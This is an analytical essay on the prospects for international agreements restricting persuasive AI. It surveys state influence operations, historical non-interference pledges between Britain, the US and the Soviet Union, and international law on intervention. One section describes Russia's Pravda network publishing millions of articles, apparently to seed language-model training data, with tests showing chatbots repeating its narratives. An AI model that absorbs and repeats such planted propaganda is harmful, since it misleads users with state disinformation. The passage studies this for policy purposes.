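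The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognized five states as nuclear powers because they already had the bomb, not because anyone had judged them responsible. When American and Soviet diplomats negotiated the treaty, their countries had thousands of nuclear warheads for use against each other. An unequal agreement can therefore work among enemies, provided that the states outside the privileged group get enough in return.

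| | Nuclear weapons | A possible equivalent for persuasive AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the technology | Five states that had tested a device before 1967 | The states ahead on some agreed date |
| What the others promise | Not to make or acquire the weapons | Not to develop or run persuasive systems |
| What the others receive | Access to peaceful nuclear technology | Health and education chatbots, and help in spotting foreign operations |
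| What the privileged states promise | To negotiate in good faith on disarmament | Not to use their systems on other members, and perhaps to give them up later |
| Who checks | Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency | A body that does not yet exist |

The offer to the excluded states is much weaker for persuasive AI than for nuclear weapons. A government that renounces nuclear weapons saves the years and the great expense of building them. Persuasive AI is cheap and, as Burtell and Woodside note, easy to copy, unlike centrifuges, so the privileged states would be offering access to something they cannot withhold.

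Peaceful persuasive AI is also much easier to convert to harmful use than reactor fuel is. Most reactor fuel contains less than 5% uranium-235, while a bomb needs around 90%, and enriching it that far takes an industrial plant that inspectors can look for. The operator of a chatbot that promotes vaccines can make it argue about an election just by changing its instructions.

Many states that renounced nuclear weapons had a powerful ally's promise of protection. Germany and Japan, for example, rely on the American arsenal. There is no obvious equivalent for persuasive AI. An ally could help to expose a foreign campaign, but threatening to persuade the other side's voters in return would not protect anyone. The ally might also run a campaign of its own, as the US military did in the Philippines in 2020 and 2021, when it used fake social media accounts to discredit China's Covid-19 vaccine.

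The excluded states would probably most value a credible promise that the trusted users would not use persuasive AI on their populations. But that promise amounts to a ban on covert use abroad, which all states could agree to without a list of trusted users.

### What governments have done

Distrust of other governments' intentions has plenty of evidence behind it, though the evidence is stronger for some states than for others.

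Russia's best-documented recent operation is a group of websites known as Portal Kombat or the Pravda network, one of the networks that feed pro-Kremlin articles to AI developers. *Portal Kombat* (2024), a technical report by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, identified at least 193 sites. Software filled them entirely with posts copied from Russian news agencies, official websites and pro-Russian Telegram channels, choosing different sources for different places. Some of the sites had carried mostly harmless local news since 2013. After the invasion of Ukraine, the operators added 41 more, mainly for towns in Ukraine, and in June 2023 they launched five for Western countries, which published 152,464 articles in less than three months. In November 2023 these five averaged about 31,000 visits each, which is very few for so much material.

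VIGINUM, a French security agency, found servers in Russia, Russian titles left on videos meant for French and German viewers, and a machine translation that turned the name of Catherine Colonna, then France's foreign minister, into "The Column". According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *French security agency reveals Russian propaganda network*, the agency also found that TigerWeb, a web developer in Crimea, played a central part in creating and running the sites. This is good evidence that the operators were Russian, but weaker evidence about who, if anyone, in Moscow gave them orders.

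Within weeks of being exposed, the Pravda network had expanded significantly in the EU, European fact-checkers reported in EDMO's *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024). NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counted over 3.6 million articles published by the network in 2024. NewsGuard also tested leading chatbots and found that they repeated the network's narratives a third of the time, as the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* reports. The test used claims that the network was known to have spread, so ordinary users would encounter its narratives less often.

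It is harder to establish whether the articles are changing the models themselves. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab, part of the American think tank the Atlantic Council, searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. It found 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. It then tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large model whose training data ended in December 2023, too early to include most of this material. But when given the first sentence of a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. The same test found nothing from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 pages from its site. DFRLab thinks the network is almost certainly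 intended to influence language models. Its success is unproven, but a government deciding whether to trust Russia will care at least as much about the attempt.

The evidence on China includes a leak of 399 pages that appear to be internal documents from GoLaxy, a company founded in 2010 by a research institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University received a link to the files in April 2025 and studied them with his colleague Brett Benson. The files describe a system that collects millions of posts, builds psychological profiles of individuals, and runs invented personas that adapt to the person they are talking to. They include profiles of 2,000 American public figures and at least 117 members of Congress. When the New York Times asked GoLaxy for comment, a section on the company's government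 relationships disappeared from its website. GoLaxy denies building psychological profiles, deploying bots or doing election-related work.

These documents may exaggerate what GoLaxy can do, because the company sells propaganda services. According to Defense One (2025), nobody has publicly confirmed that the Chinese government directly controls the firm. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025) says only that GoLaxy "apparently deployed" AI-driven campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Anthony Vinci's New York Times article *A spy's guide to fighting AI-driven propaganda and disinformation* (October 2026) states as fact that GoLaxy used the system in Hong Kong in 2020 and before Taiwan's 2024 election, and adds that it was likely acting for the Chinese government. The Record names DeepSeek as the AI behind the personas, but DeepSeek was only founded in 2023, so GoLaxy must have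 used something older for whatever it did in Hong Kong in 2020.

The evidence is firmest for the American case, because officials have admitted it. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, contractors, analysts and researchers. In spring 2020 the US military began using fake accounts to attack Chinese masks, test kits and vaccines in the Philippines, a US treaty ally. A senior officer who took part said, "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud." Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X, most posing as Filipinos. The military used other accounts to tell Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East that the Chinese vaccine contained pork gelatin.

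At least six senior American diplomats objected to the Pentagon's Covid propaganda campaign, but they could not stop it because a secret order from 2019 let commanders bypass the State Department. Facebook's staff easily identified the accounts and complained in the summer of 2020. The Pentagon promised to stop spreading Covid propaganda, but the campaign continued into 2021, and some deceptive posts appeared even after the White House banned anti-vaccine messages that spring. Reuters could not establish how many people saw the posts or whether anybody died because of them. But the Pentagon broke its promise to an American company even though the company could observe the violation, and a foreign government would not expect to be treated any better.

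*Unheard Voice* (2022), by Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, analysed 146 accounts that Twitter had removed and dozens of Facebook and Instagram accounts, pages and groups that Meta had removed. Part of the Twitter set belonged to an openly American messaging programme. The rest were covert and used computer-generated faces and sham news outlets to criticise Russia, China and Iran. The average tweet received 0.49 likes. Neither company named a sponsor, though Twitter gave the United States and Great Britain as the presumptive countries of origin.

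After these exposures, the Pentagon reviewed its practices and the methods changed. In *Fewer Bots, More Ads*, Renée DiResta (2026), who had co-written *Unheard Voice*, examined seven connected news sites and found no sign of fake accounts promoting them. The sites' X accounts had few followers but more than 67 million views in total, apparently because somebody was paying to promote the posts. General Dynamics Information Technology, the contractor that handled the anti-vaccine campaign, was running Google adverts for all seven sites. DiResta notes that this does not prove who controlled the content.

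Smaller powers run such operations too. In August 2024 OpenAI closed ChatGPT accounts that an Iranian operation was using to write about the American presidential election. Three months earlier it had closed the accounts of STOIC, an Israeli political marketing firm. The New York Times then reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had paid STOIC about $2 million for a campaign that used fake accounts to urge American lawmakers to support the war in Gaza. The ministry denied involvement. If the Times report is right, this was another case of a government targeting a close partner.

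The record is uneven partly because studies of modern operations have, according to Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, overwhelmingly concentrated on authoritarian states such as Russia, China and Iran. A government with no known operations may be hiding them well. The Pentagon's audit criticised its contractor for doing too little to conceal where the fake accounts came from. Requiring a clean record would encourage governments to hide their operations better rather than stop them.

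### Information or propaganda

Even governments that agreed on all these facts would describe them differently. In February 2026 the Russian state outlet Sputnik covered a report from NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Latvia. In the passages Sputnik quotes, the centre's researchers warn that adversaries could build digital replicas of whole populations and use them to test whether propaganda would work. Sputnik headlined its article *NATO in Panic Over AI 'Mind Control'* (2026) and claimed that the alliance had been "weaponizing it for decades", but nothing in the article supports that claim. Any government could use the technique, but NATO's researchers presented it as a danger from adversaries, and Sputnik turned their warning into an accusation against NATO.

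Western writers can be just as selective while keeping to the facts, because true reports about the other side are enough to build a convincing case. Vinci, a former CIA officer, lists Russian and Chinese operations and calls for Americans to learn to think like spies. One of his examples is CopyCop, a set of imitation local news sites that the French government has linked to Russian military intelligence. He leaves out the Pentagon's fake Filipino accounts and the campaign on Chinese social media that, according to Reuters, President Trump authorised the CIA to run in 2019. In 2022, Chinese state media did the reverse when China Daily's *Deceptive tactics deployed to promote pro-West, anti-China narratives on social media* reported the findings of *Unheard Voice*.

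Official definitions do little to help. In *Hostile State Disinformation in the Internet Age*, Richard Clarke (2024) defines an influence operation as a state's campaign to win foreign support for its policies or turn people against another state. These campaigns can include bribery and disinformation, but also true stories, disaster relief, scholarships and cultural exchanges. Clarke, who once worked on intelligence at the State Department, is writing about the threat to the United States, but most American public diplomacy would also fit his definition.

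The sites DiResta studied show how hard the line would be to draw in practice. One, Entorno Diario, published for Latin American readers. About 70% of the 553 articles she recovered mentioned China or Chinese organisations, and none seemed to portray Chinese involvement in the region favourably. But when she checked 42 that the site had promoted on X, she found mostly real events, traceable sources and only one major factual error. The slant came from what the editors chose to cover and how they framed it. An article about a murder in Bogotá, for instance, brought up a Chinese company's delay in building a local hospital, because the victim had to go to one further away.

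A Chinese official would call this propaganda, and an American official could answer that the stories were accurate. They could also argue about whether it was covert. Two of the other sites disclosed US government funding, without mentioning the military, but their social media profiles did not. Across the whole network, DiResta found only one user who had correctly identified who was paying. A council deciding whether the United States could remain a trusted user would have to rule on both disputes, and its members would probably vote with their allies.

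### Who would run the regime

The states most likely to be left off the list would also distrust whoever administered it. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation helped negotiate the Global Digital Compact, a UN framework for cooperation on digital technology. She said on the podcast Global Dispatches that developing countries had resisted language on AI safety. They asked whether safety was "a way to prevent access" and suspected another non-proliferation treaty. This is one negotiator's recollection, and it concerns AI in general. Dwan also sees more agreement today that governments need to discuss safety. But under a trusted-user regime the suspicion would be correct, because the regime's purpose is to deny access.

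These countries also have their own reasons to be wary of the likely administrators. The Pentagon's vaccine campaign targeted Filipinos and Central Asians, and Entorno Diario targeted Latin Americans. Clarke recalls that Soviet intelligence in the 1980s convinced much of Africa that the United States had invented HIV as a weapon. Under a regime run by the great powers, these populations would have to rely on the restraint of states that have targeted them.

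An independent secretariat might reassure states, but it would need to know who was running covert campaigns. Intelligence services and social media companies in a few countries hold much of that information, so the secretariat would depend on what they chose to share.

Western governments cannot count on one another here either. In February 2025 the American attorney general disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. Two months later the State Department closed the office that had replaced its Global Engagement Center, once the main American body for exposing foreign propaganda. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the work had served to censor Americans. Companies have also cut back, and a Lawfare podcast discussed how the decline of platforms' monitoring teams had made influence operations harder to detect. Allies that used to rely on American warnings may no longer receive them.

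The United States and the EU also disagree about what the rules for platforms should be. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because the company's public record of its advertising was inadequate. Later that month the US government barred five Europeans from entering the country, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most closely associated with the law, and accused them of pressing American platforms to censor opinions. Because X has no comprehensive searchable archive of its adverts, DiResta had to infer from viewing figures that somebody had paid to promote the Pentagon-linked sites. Such an archive would have helped to expose an American operation, but the US government associates it with a censorship law, while the EU regards it as basic transparency. The two sides would have trouble agreeing on how to supervise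 China's systems while they disagree about whether such supervision is censorship.

### Why new governments would not solve the problem

Three of the causes of this distrust lie in the technology and in the way states are organised, so better relations or new leaders would reduce only some of it.

An outsider cannot tell from a government's tools and staff what it means to do with them, because defensive and offensive tools are nearly the same and people can change sides. To notice that a foreign campaign is moving opinion, a government has to monitor what people think, and a propagandist can use the same monitoring to decide whom to approach and what to say. According to a New York Times report in the AI Incident Database, GoLaxy says publicly that it analyses public sentiment for Chinese companies and the government, but claims in leaked documents that it can also reshape that sentiment.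 A digital replica of a population, like those in the NATO report, would be just as useful for preparing a defence as for planning an attack. DiResta mentions a contractor who ran websites for the American military until the Pentagon ended the contract, and whom Sputnik then hired.

Open societies are also easier to reach than closed ones. In 2014 RT could advertise on the sides of buses in Washington. Russia has since banned Facebook, so when one of the sites DiResta examined bought Facebook adverts for its Russian-language coverage, it aimed them at regions of Ukraine. Clarke argues that the American government can act against foreign propaganda because foreign powers have no right to free speech under the US Constitution. But it must first show clearly that a state is responsible, and the people who spread the message are usually Americans who believe they are acting on their own and whose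 speech is protected.

A democracy might gain more protection than an authoritarian rival from a ban on persuasive AI that everyone obeyed, because the rival already blocks much foreign material. The democracy would also have more to fear from a ban that the rival secretly broke, because it could not respond by blocking foreign material itself. An authoritarian government may feel less secure than its censorship suggests, particularly if it knows about campaigns like the one the CIA ran in China. But it would want to keep its censorship whatever it signed, and the democracy would see that as keeping a defense it lacks while both sides stopped using persuasive AI against each other.

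Many governments also want to use the tools on their own citizens. In *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression*, Harrison and Wisniak (2026) report that Egypt deployed an AI system to scan Facebook, WhatsApp and other services for 26 categories of content, from defamation of religion to calls for protest. They also describe a 2025 campaign in which people linked to the Chinese state circulated a fabricated video of Rushan Abbas, who leads a Uyghur rights group in the United States. They acknowledge that such cases are hard to document and that much of the evidence is incomplete. Democracies have more benign uses in mind, such as persuading people to get vaccinated, but they would also want to keep systems that change their citizens' behaviour.

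Governments of both kinds might therefore agree to exempt domestic use. But a system that can persuade a government's own citizens can also persuade foreigners who speak the same language, and English, Spanish, Arabic and Russian are each spoken in many countries. The exemption would also lead to a dispute over exiles. China could describe messages to Uyghurs in the United States as a domestic matter, while the United States would see a foreign government targeting people on its soil.

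### Whether a bad record rules out an agreement

The record could mean that no agreement is possible. These governments continued their operations even when they had few visible results, and after exposure they often adapted instead of stopping. Portal Kombat grew, and General Dynamics won a $493 million contract in February 2024 to continue providing clandestine influence services to the American military. Governments also use one another's conduct to justify their own. Chinese officials suggested in March 2020 that an American soldier had brought Covid to Wuhan, and Pentagon officials cited such claims as a reason for their own campaign. That campaign supports China's long-standing complaint that the United States manipulates social media. A written promise would have to break this cycle, and each government could claim that the other had broken the promise first.

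But the same record contains some restraint. The White House stopped the vaccine campaign, though slowly. The Pentagon then withdrew parts of the 2019 order, required commanders to work closely with American diplomats, and restricted messages aimed at whole populations. Its contractors seem to have replaced invented people with adverts and a vague disclosure of government funding. The aim of influencing foreigners did not change, but a large military proved able to give up some deceptive methods when they became embarrassing. Those methods had also achieved little. The fake accounts averaged half a like per tweet, so the government lost little by giving them up. It would be sacrificing more if AI made such accounts more effective.

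Governments do not need to trust each other to reach agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range missiles in 1972, during the Vietnam War, because each could count the other's launchers from space and neither wanted to pay for an endless arms race. Friendly governments seldom need treaties of this kind. When a government has a bad record, its promise alone will not be enough, and what else is needed depends on the design of the agreement.

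A trusted-user regime would always depend on trust, because the approved governments would keep working systems. Inspectors could confirm that a system existed and was licensed, but not whom a government would use it to persuade next month. More inspection would not solve this, because members would still have to trust each government to use a permitted system acceptably. Burtell and Woodside were right about this problem, and the evidence is stronger than their half sentence on it suggests. It includes operations against allies and a broken promise to stop, and some of it concerns the governments that a Western drafter would list first as trusted users.

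A universal moratorium requires less trust, because each government need only be confident of detecting violations in time to respond. Distrust makes detection harder and more expensive, since suspicious governments will demand more access to one another's laboratories while allowing less access to their own. Detection would still be possible in principle, though every exemption would bring back some of the need for trust.

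## What earlier promises to stop hostile propaganda achieved

Governments have promised for more than a century not to direct hostile propaganda at one another's publics, but most of these promises changed little. The first major case of the twentieth century is unusually well documented because both governments published their sides of the dispute.

### Britain and Soviet Russia, 1921 to 1927

In March 1921 Britain became the first great power to sign a trade agreement with the Soviet government. The Soviet government needed the trade, and Britain wanted an end to communist agitation in its empire, so the negotiators made the rest of the agreement conditional on restraint in propaganda. Each side promised not to conduct, outside its own borders, "any official propaganda, direct or indirect" against the other's institutions (HM Stationery Office, *Index to Treaty Series 1921*, 1922). The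 Soviet government also promised not to encourage hostile action against British interests in Asia, especially in India and Afghanistan. Britain made a similar promise about the countries that had broken away from the Russian Empire.

The clause was stronger than most of its successors. It counted helping or encouraging other people's propaganda as official propaganda. If one party broke it, the other could abandon the whole agreement as soon as it had given the violator a reasonable opportunity to explain or remedy the violation. But only the two governments could decide whether a violation had occurred.

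Lord Curzon, the British foreign secretary, made his first complaint within six months, about speeches at a Moscow congress of the Communist International, or Comintern, which directed communist parties around the world. *Die Proteste der Vereinigten Staaten und anderer Mächte bei der Sowjetregierung* (1935), published in a German law journal, reproduces the exchange. Maxim Litvinov, a senior Soviet diplomat, replied that being based in Moscow did not make the Comintern the Soviet government. He said that a rival socialist body was based in Brussels and had a British cabinet minister on its executive, yet nobody blamed Belgium or Britain for its actions. The British answered that the Comintern's executive included Lenin and Trotsky. Investigators now have much the same argument about GoLaxy's relationship to the Chinese government.

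The Soviet side also dismissed the 1921 evidence as the work of forgers and paid informers. In May 1923 Curzon therefore relied mainly on Soviet messages that Britain had intercepted. His memorandum, in HM Stationery Office's *Correspondence between His Majesty's Government and the Soviet Government* (1923), quotes the Soviet envoy in Kabul, Fyodor Raskolnikov, as arranging to send 3,000 roubles and ten boxes of cartridges to Waziristan, on India's frontier. It also quotes the envoy in Tehran, Boris Shumyatsky, as asking for 300,000 tomans to pay for anti-British work. Curzon gave Moscow ten days to apologise, recall the officials responsible and settle several unrelated disputes. Otherwise, Britain would consider itself free of the agreement.

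In its *Reply of Soviet Government to His Majesty's Government* (HM Stationery Office, 1923), the Soviet government called the quotations a mixture of invention and doctored telegrams. It added that if the message about the cartridges was genuine, the help came from somebody unconnected to the Russian government, whom it declined to name out of courtesy. It claimed to have similar reports about British agents in the Caucasus and Central Asia, but considered such material too unreliable to support a protest. It also disputed Britain's reading of the clause, arguing that friendly relations with the peoples of the East did not violate it merely because Britain regarded them as anti-British. Moscow proposed a conference, but according to *Time*, Britain refused to hold one to discuss whether the charges were true.

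Moscow nevertheless gave way on most points. *Curzon's Ultimatum and Its Impact on the USSR Policy Towards Poland*, a study based on Soviet diplomatic archives, reports that the Soviet government released British trawlers, paid compensation to British subjects and temporarily halted the most prominent trials of clergy. It officially refused to recall the two envoys, but withdrew Raskolnikov in February 1924 and Shumyatsky in April 1925. However, The Spectator (1923) reported in June 1923 that the Kabul envoy was already gone. It also reported a wider, reciprocal promise on propaganda. In a speech in *The International Situation and the Red Army* (Marxists Internet Archive), Trotsky described this as a promise to do nothing worse to Britain than Britain did to Soviet Russia.

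The Soviets seem to have made these concessions because they feared losing trade and being invaded. The Soviet reply quoted in The Spectator described a break in trade "not only as an economic loss but as a political disaster". According to the archival study, Soviet leaders thought the ultimatum was diplomatic preparation for a new foreign invasion, and considered offering Poland generous trade terms to keep it from joining in. A threat merely to end a ban on persuasive AI would not raise either fear.

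The effect on propaganda itself was smaller and did not last. In his memorandum, Curzon conceded that there had been "some slight curtailment" of Soviet agents' activity in Asia after his first complaint, but said that it had then resumed. In July 1925 Austen Chamberlain, by then foreign secretary, told Parliament that he could not call the agreement loyally observed (Hansard, 1925). Later that month an MP reminded him that Britain had offered in 1923 to raise any new violation immediately rather than let complaints pile up (Hansard, 1925).

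In May 1927, police raided the London offices of the Soviet trade delegation and Arcos, a Soviet trading company, looking for a missing secret document that they did not find. The prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, then read intercepted telegrams aloud in the House of Commons (Hansard, 1927). Soviet diplomats had denied any connection with Mikhail Borodin, an adviser to the Chinese Nationalists, but one telegram contained instructions for him to take his orders directly from Moscow. Baldwin announced that Britain would end the agreement and diplomatic relations. He said the government had not approached Moscow about the documents first, though he had cited a formal warning in February.

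The University of Warwick's *The ARCOS raid and the break in Anglo-Soviet relations, 1927* notes that the raid itself breached the trade agreement, and that after Britain published the telegrams as proof, the Soviets switched to a code the British could not break. An intelligence service that traces a covert AI campaign through a hacked server would also have to choose between publishing its evidence to convince other governments and keeping its access.

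### Roosevelt and Litvinov, 1933

The United States did not recognise the Soviet government until November 1933. *Communications between the President Franklin D. Roosevelt and Maxim Litvinov* (Roosevelt and Litvinov, 1933) contains the letters that set out the terms, which improved on the British clause. Litvinov, by then foreign commissar, promised that his government would restrain everyone in its service, and every organisation it controlled or funded, from any act "overt or covert" that might harm American order or security. The promise covered propaganda for changing the American political system by force. He also promised that his government would not allow any group with that aim on its territory.

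Under the last promise, Washington no longer had to prove that Moscow directed a group, only that Moscow let it operate. That should have ended the argument about the Comintern, but the letter did not name it. Roosevelt's promise applied only "within the limits of the powers conferred by the Constitution" and American law, so he had not agreed to suppress an anti-Soviet newspaper in Chicago and could not have done so.

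By August 1934 the U.S. State Department was listing what it regarded as violations of the pledge. In a telegram the following July, it told William Bullitt, its ambassador in Moscow, that the Comintern would violate the pledge merely by discussing the American communist party's activities at a meeting in the Soviet Union, or by letting American communists take part. Bullitt told the department in another telegram that he had hinted to Soviet officials that relations might end. He thought this might restrain a Comintern congress due that summer.

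The congress went ahead with American communists among the speakers. On 25 August 1935 Bullitt delivered a protest to Nikolai Krestinsky, a deputy commissar, who said before reading it that it would be rejected if it concerned the Comintern (Bullitt 1935). Two days later the Soviet government formally replied that it had accepted no obligations of any kind about the Comintern. Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, answered publicly that the wording "irrefutably covers" the Comintern and that the Soviet government had absolute power over what organisations did on its soil.

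Washington took no further action. The Press Association's *Russian Reds*, a report from Washington, described relations as damaged but reported no present intention of breaking them. Britain, Italy, Latvia and Japan also protested about the congress, each citing its own agreement with Moscow. Moscow complained in return about Japan's support for anti-communist Russians in Manchuria.

A court would probably not have helped. *Concerning a Russian Pledge* (1935), a comment in an American law journal, suggested that Moscow would not want judges examining its ties to the Comintern. It added that Washington might refuse to treat an obvious violation as an open question, and might doubt that a ruling would change anything.

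The congress may have shown some restraint, since Bullitt found "no important reference to the United States" in its printed resolutions. His warnings may have had some influence, but so may the Comintern's growing concern with fascism in Europe, and the resolutions still contained a general programme for world revolution. On the whole the pledge failed. Its wording was better than that of 1921 and nobody disputed that the congress had taken place, but the United States had no penalty that it was willing to impose.

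### The pledge on commercial hacking, 2015

The best-known modern case of two rival powers agreeing to limit covert digital activity concerned theft rather than persuasion. In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer to give its companies a commercial advantage. The agreement still allowed ordinary spying. China soon made a similar promise to Britain, and the G20 endorsed the principle that November.

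The United States had already put pressure on China. In May 2014 it had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and in the weeks before the summit American newspapers reported that the government was preparing sanctions. Xi was about to make a state visit and would not have wanted sanctions to spoil it.

Known intrusions became less frequent. In *Redline Drawn* (2016), the American security company FireEye counted 262 break-ins by 72 groups it suspected of operating from China. The number of networks under attack at one time dropped from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. Most of these targets were American.

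FireEye dated the start of the decline to the middle of 2014, more than a year before the pledge. It pointed to several possible causes, including the American charges, public exposure of the hackers and Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces. Its figures cover only the intrusions it detected. If the hacking passed from easily detected military units to more careful civilian intelligence officers, part of the decline would reflect better concealment.

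The improvement did not last. In late 2018 a senior official at the National Security Agency, the American electronic spy agency, said publicly that China was no longer keeping to the agreement. That December, American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign on behalf of the Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations. At best, American pressure and the pledge together reduced commercial theft for two or three years.

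Even that would be hard to repeat for persuasive AI. A hacked company can sometimes find the intruder's tools on its computers, but a voter who has changed her mind after talking to a chatbot has no comparable evidence, and she may have changed it for good reasons.

### Russia's offers since 2017

In December 2017 BuzzFeed News reported that Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, had brought a proposal to Washington that July for the two governments to promise not to interfere in each other's domestic politics. American officials declined, saying it was not the time for such a deal. Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, has since cited the 1933 letters as a model.

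In September 2020, six weeks before the American presidential election, President Putin publicly proposed that Russia and the United States exchange guarantees of non-interference, including in elections and by digital means. John Demers, the head of the Justice Department's national security division, dismissed the statement as dishonest and cheap propaganda.

The United States had reasons to refuse. Russia denied interfering in the 2016 election, and would presumably have denied that any similar conduct later on broke its promise. A broad promise could also have covered American grants to Russian election monitors and human rights groups, which Russia regards as interference and the United States regards as support for democracy. But by refusing, the United States also passed up the chance to propose a narrower text, such as a ban on fake accounts and hacked documents, and see whether Russia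 would reject it. The offers are therefore weak evidence about whether a pledge could have worked.

### Treaties and declarations open to all states

The League of Nations tried a general treaty when radio was a new means of persuasion. In the 1936 convention on broadcasting in the cause of peace, governments agreed to stop broadcasts from their territory that incited people elsewhere to act against the order or security of another member state. They also agreed to prohibit incitement to war, and false statements likely to harm international understanding if those responsible knew or should have known they were false. Members could take disputes to arbitration or the international court.

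The convention came into force in 1938, but Germany, Italy and Japan stayed out, so it did not bind the governments whose broadcasts most worried its supporters. The United States stayed out too. Britain and France were members, but left in the 1980s along with Australia and the Netherlands. By then a treaty meant to restrain aggressive broadcasters had become more attractive to governments that jammed foreign radio, and the Soviet Union and several of its allies joined in the same decade.

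The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty that the United Nations adopted in 1966, has far more members. Article 20 requires them to prohibit by law propaganda for war, as well as advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". A chatbot that quietly argues for lower tariffs or against a candidate violates neither prohibition, and its users can appeal to Article 19 to defend their access to it.

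Several democracies limited even this narrow commitment. When the United States ratified the covenant in 1992, it declared that Article 20 did not require any restriction on speech that its constitution protects. Britain, Australia, the Nordic countries and others also entered reservations. Russia is bound by the article without a reservation, but its state television still promoted the invasion of Ukraine. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. The UN committee that monitors the covenant can criticise a government's laws but cannot penalise the government.

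In December 1981 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration against intervention and interference in other states' affairs. It includes a duty to refrain from "any defamatory campaign, vilification or hostile propaganda" for that purpose, and a right and duty to combat false or distorted news that could be seen as interference. The vote was 120 to 22, with six abstentions. The Soviet Union, whose army was then occupying Afghanistan, voted in favour, as did the rest of the Soviet bloc and most developing countries. The United States and most of its allies voted against. Such declarations are not binding, and the split vote made it hard to claim that this one expressed law that all states accepted.

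### Information security or free expression

The same division has continued into the internet era, partly because governments use different words for the problem. Western officials usually speak of cybersecurity, meaning the protection of computers, networks and data. Russian and Chinese officials prefer "information security", which also covers the political effects of what people read. A hacked power station is a threat under either term, but a truthful article about corruption that sets off protests is a threat only to information security.

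In 2009 the members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which includes Russia, China and several Central Asian states, signed an agreement that lists as a threat information harmful to other countries' political systems and their "spiritual, moral and cultural environment". In 2011 Russia, China and two Central Asian governments proposed a code of conduct at the UN based on similar ideas. It asked states to cooperate in curbing information that incited terrorism, separatism or extremism, or that undermined other countries' stability. A revised version in 2015 dropped some of this wording and asked states not to use information technology to interfere in one another's internal affairs. The General Assembly has adopted neither version.

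Supporters of such rules have reasons other than censorship. A small country may get most of its news and entertainment from foreign platforms that it cannot regulate, and the Philippines had no say in what American military contractors told its citizens about vaccines. Free expression is also a weak objection to these rules when the speaker is a foreign army using a false name. But a rule against undermining stability would protect a government from its critics too. It would also give that government a reason to demand that other countries silence exiles and journalists on their territory. The United States made a similar demand of the Soviet Union in 1935.

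American law adds a more specific obstacle, because Americans have a right to receive foreign speech even though foreign states may have no right to free speech in the United States. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. If the government signed a broad ban on foreign political content, it could have trouble enforcing the ban at home. Clarke fears that officials with power to block posts would eventually abuse it for political ends, and he is more comfortable with disclosure. In 2017, for example, the Justice Department made RT register as a foreign agent, which required it to reveal its sponsor but not to stop broadcasting.

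European governments have voted against content restrictions at the UN, but the EU has imposed some of its own. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU banned RT and Sputnik from broadcasting in its territory, and an EU court upheld the measure against RT France that July. The EU could defend this as a temporary response to war propaganda from a state that had just attacked its neighbour. Still, Russian diplomats can reasonably ask why Europe may restrict harmful foreign information while objecting to a treaty that would let others do the same.

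UN negotiators have made progress mostly by avoiding the dispute. In 2015 a group of government experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms, such as not attacking critical infrastructure, and the General Assembly called on states to be guided by them. None of the norms prohibits influencing opinion. In 2021 a later group, which included American, Russian and Chinese experts, acknowledged a worrying increase in states' use of covert online campaigns to influence other countries, but added no new rule against them.

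A wider working group, open to every UN member, finished its work in July 2025. Its members agreed to replace it with a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, due to start in 2026. The forum decides by consensus, so any government can block a binding rule on content or an agreement that leaves content out. It could host talks on covert persuasion, but its members have not settled whether its work should cover persuasion.

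### Whether the law already forbids covert persuasion

A new agreement would matter less if existing law already prohibited what it was meant to stop. Customary international law, which binds states through general practice rather than a treaty, forbids one state from intervening in matters that another is entitled to decide for itself. The clearest example is choosing a government, so an influence operation aimed at an election concerns a protected choice.

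But the law also requires coercion, which the International Court of Justice called the "very essence" of prohibited intervention in its 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua. Arming rebels is coercive, and so is threatening to cut off a country's fuel unless it changes its policy. Persuading a voter doesn't force anyone to do anything. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but unofficial work by legal experts on how international law applies to cyber operations, accordingly distinguishes coercion from persuasion and propaganda.

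Some lawyers interpret coercion more broadly, as depriving a state of control over its own decisions. Changing the vote count would qualify, even though nobody receives a threat. Sending thousands of people the wrong polling date might too, since it prevents them from voting. On this view, enough secrecy and deception could also make persuasion unlawful, because an electorate that does not know a foreign state is speaking has lost some control over its choice. But voters deceived in this way still choose, and can still hear the other side. The measured effects of AI persuasion also make the argument harder to defend, because a shift of a few points that mostly fades within months does not look much like lost control.

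Governments have given a few examples of what they would consider unlawful. Germany argued in 2021 that disinformation that deliberately set off riots and seriously disrupted an election might be comparable to supporting rebels. New Zealand suggested in 2020 that a prolonged disinformation campaign that significantly undermined another country's response to a pandemic might break the rule. The Pentagon's vaccine campaign in the Philippines closely resembles New Zealand's example, except that nobody has established how much harm it did. Germany and New Zealand were giving their own opinions, and no international court has yet found a state responsible for covertly persuading foreign voters.

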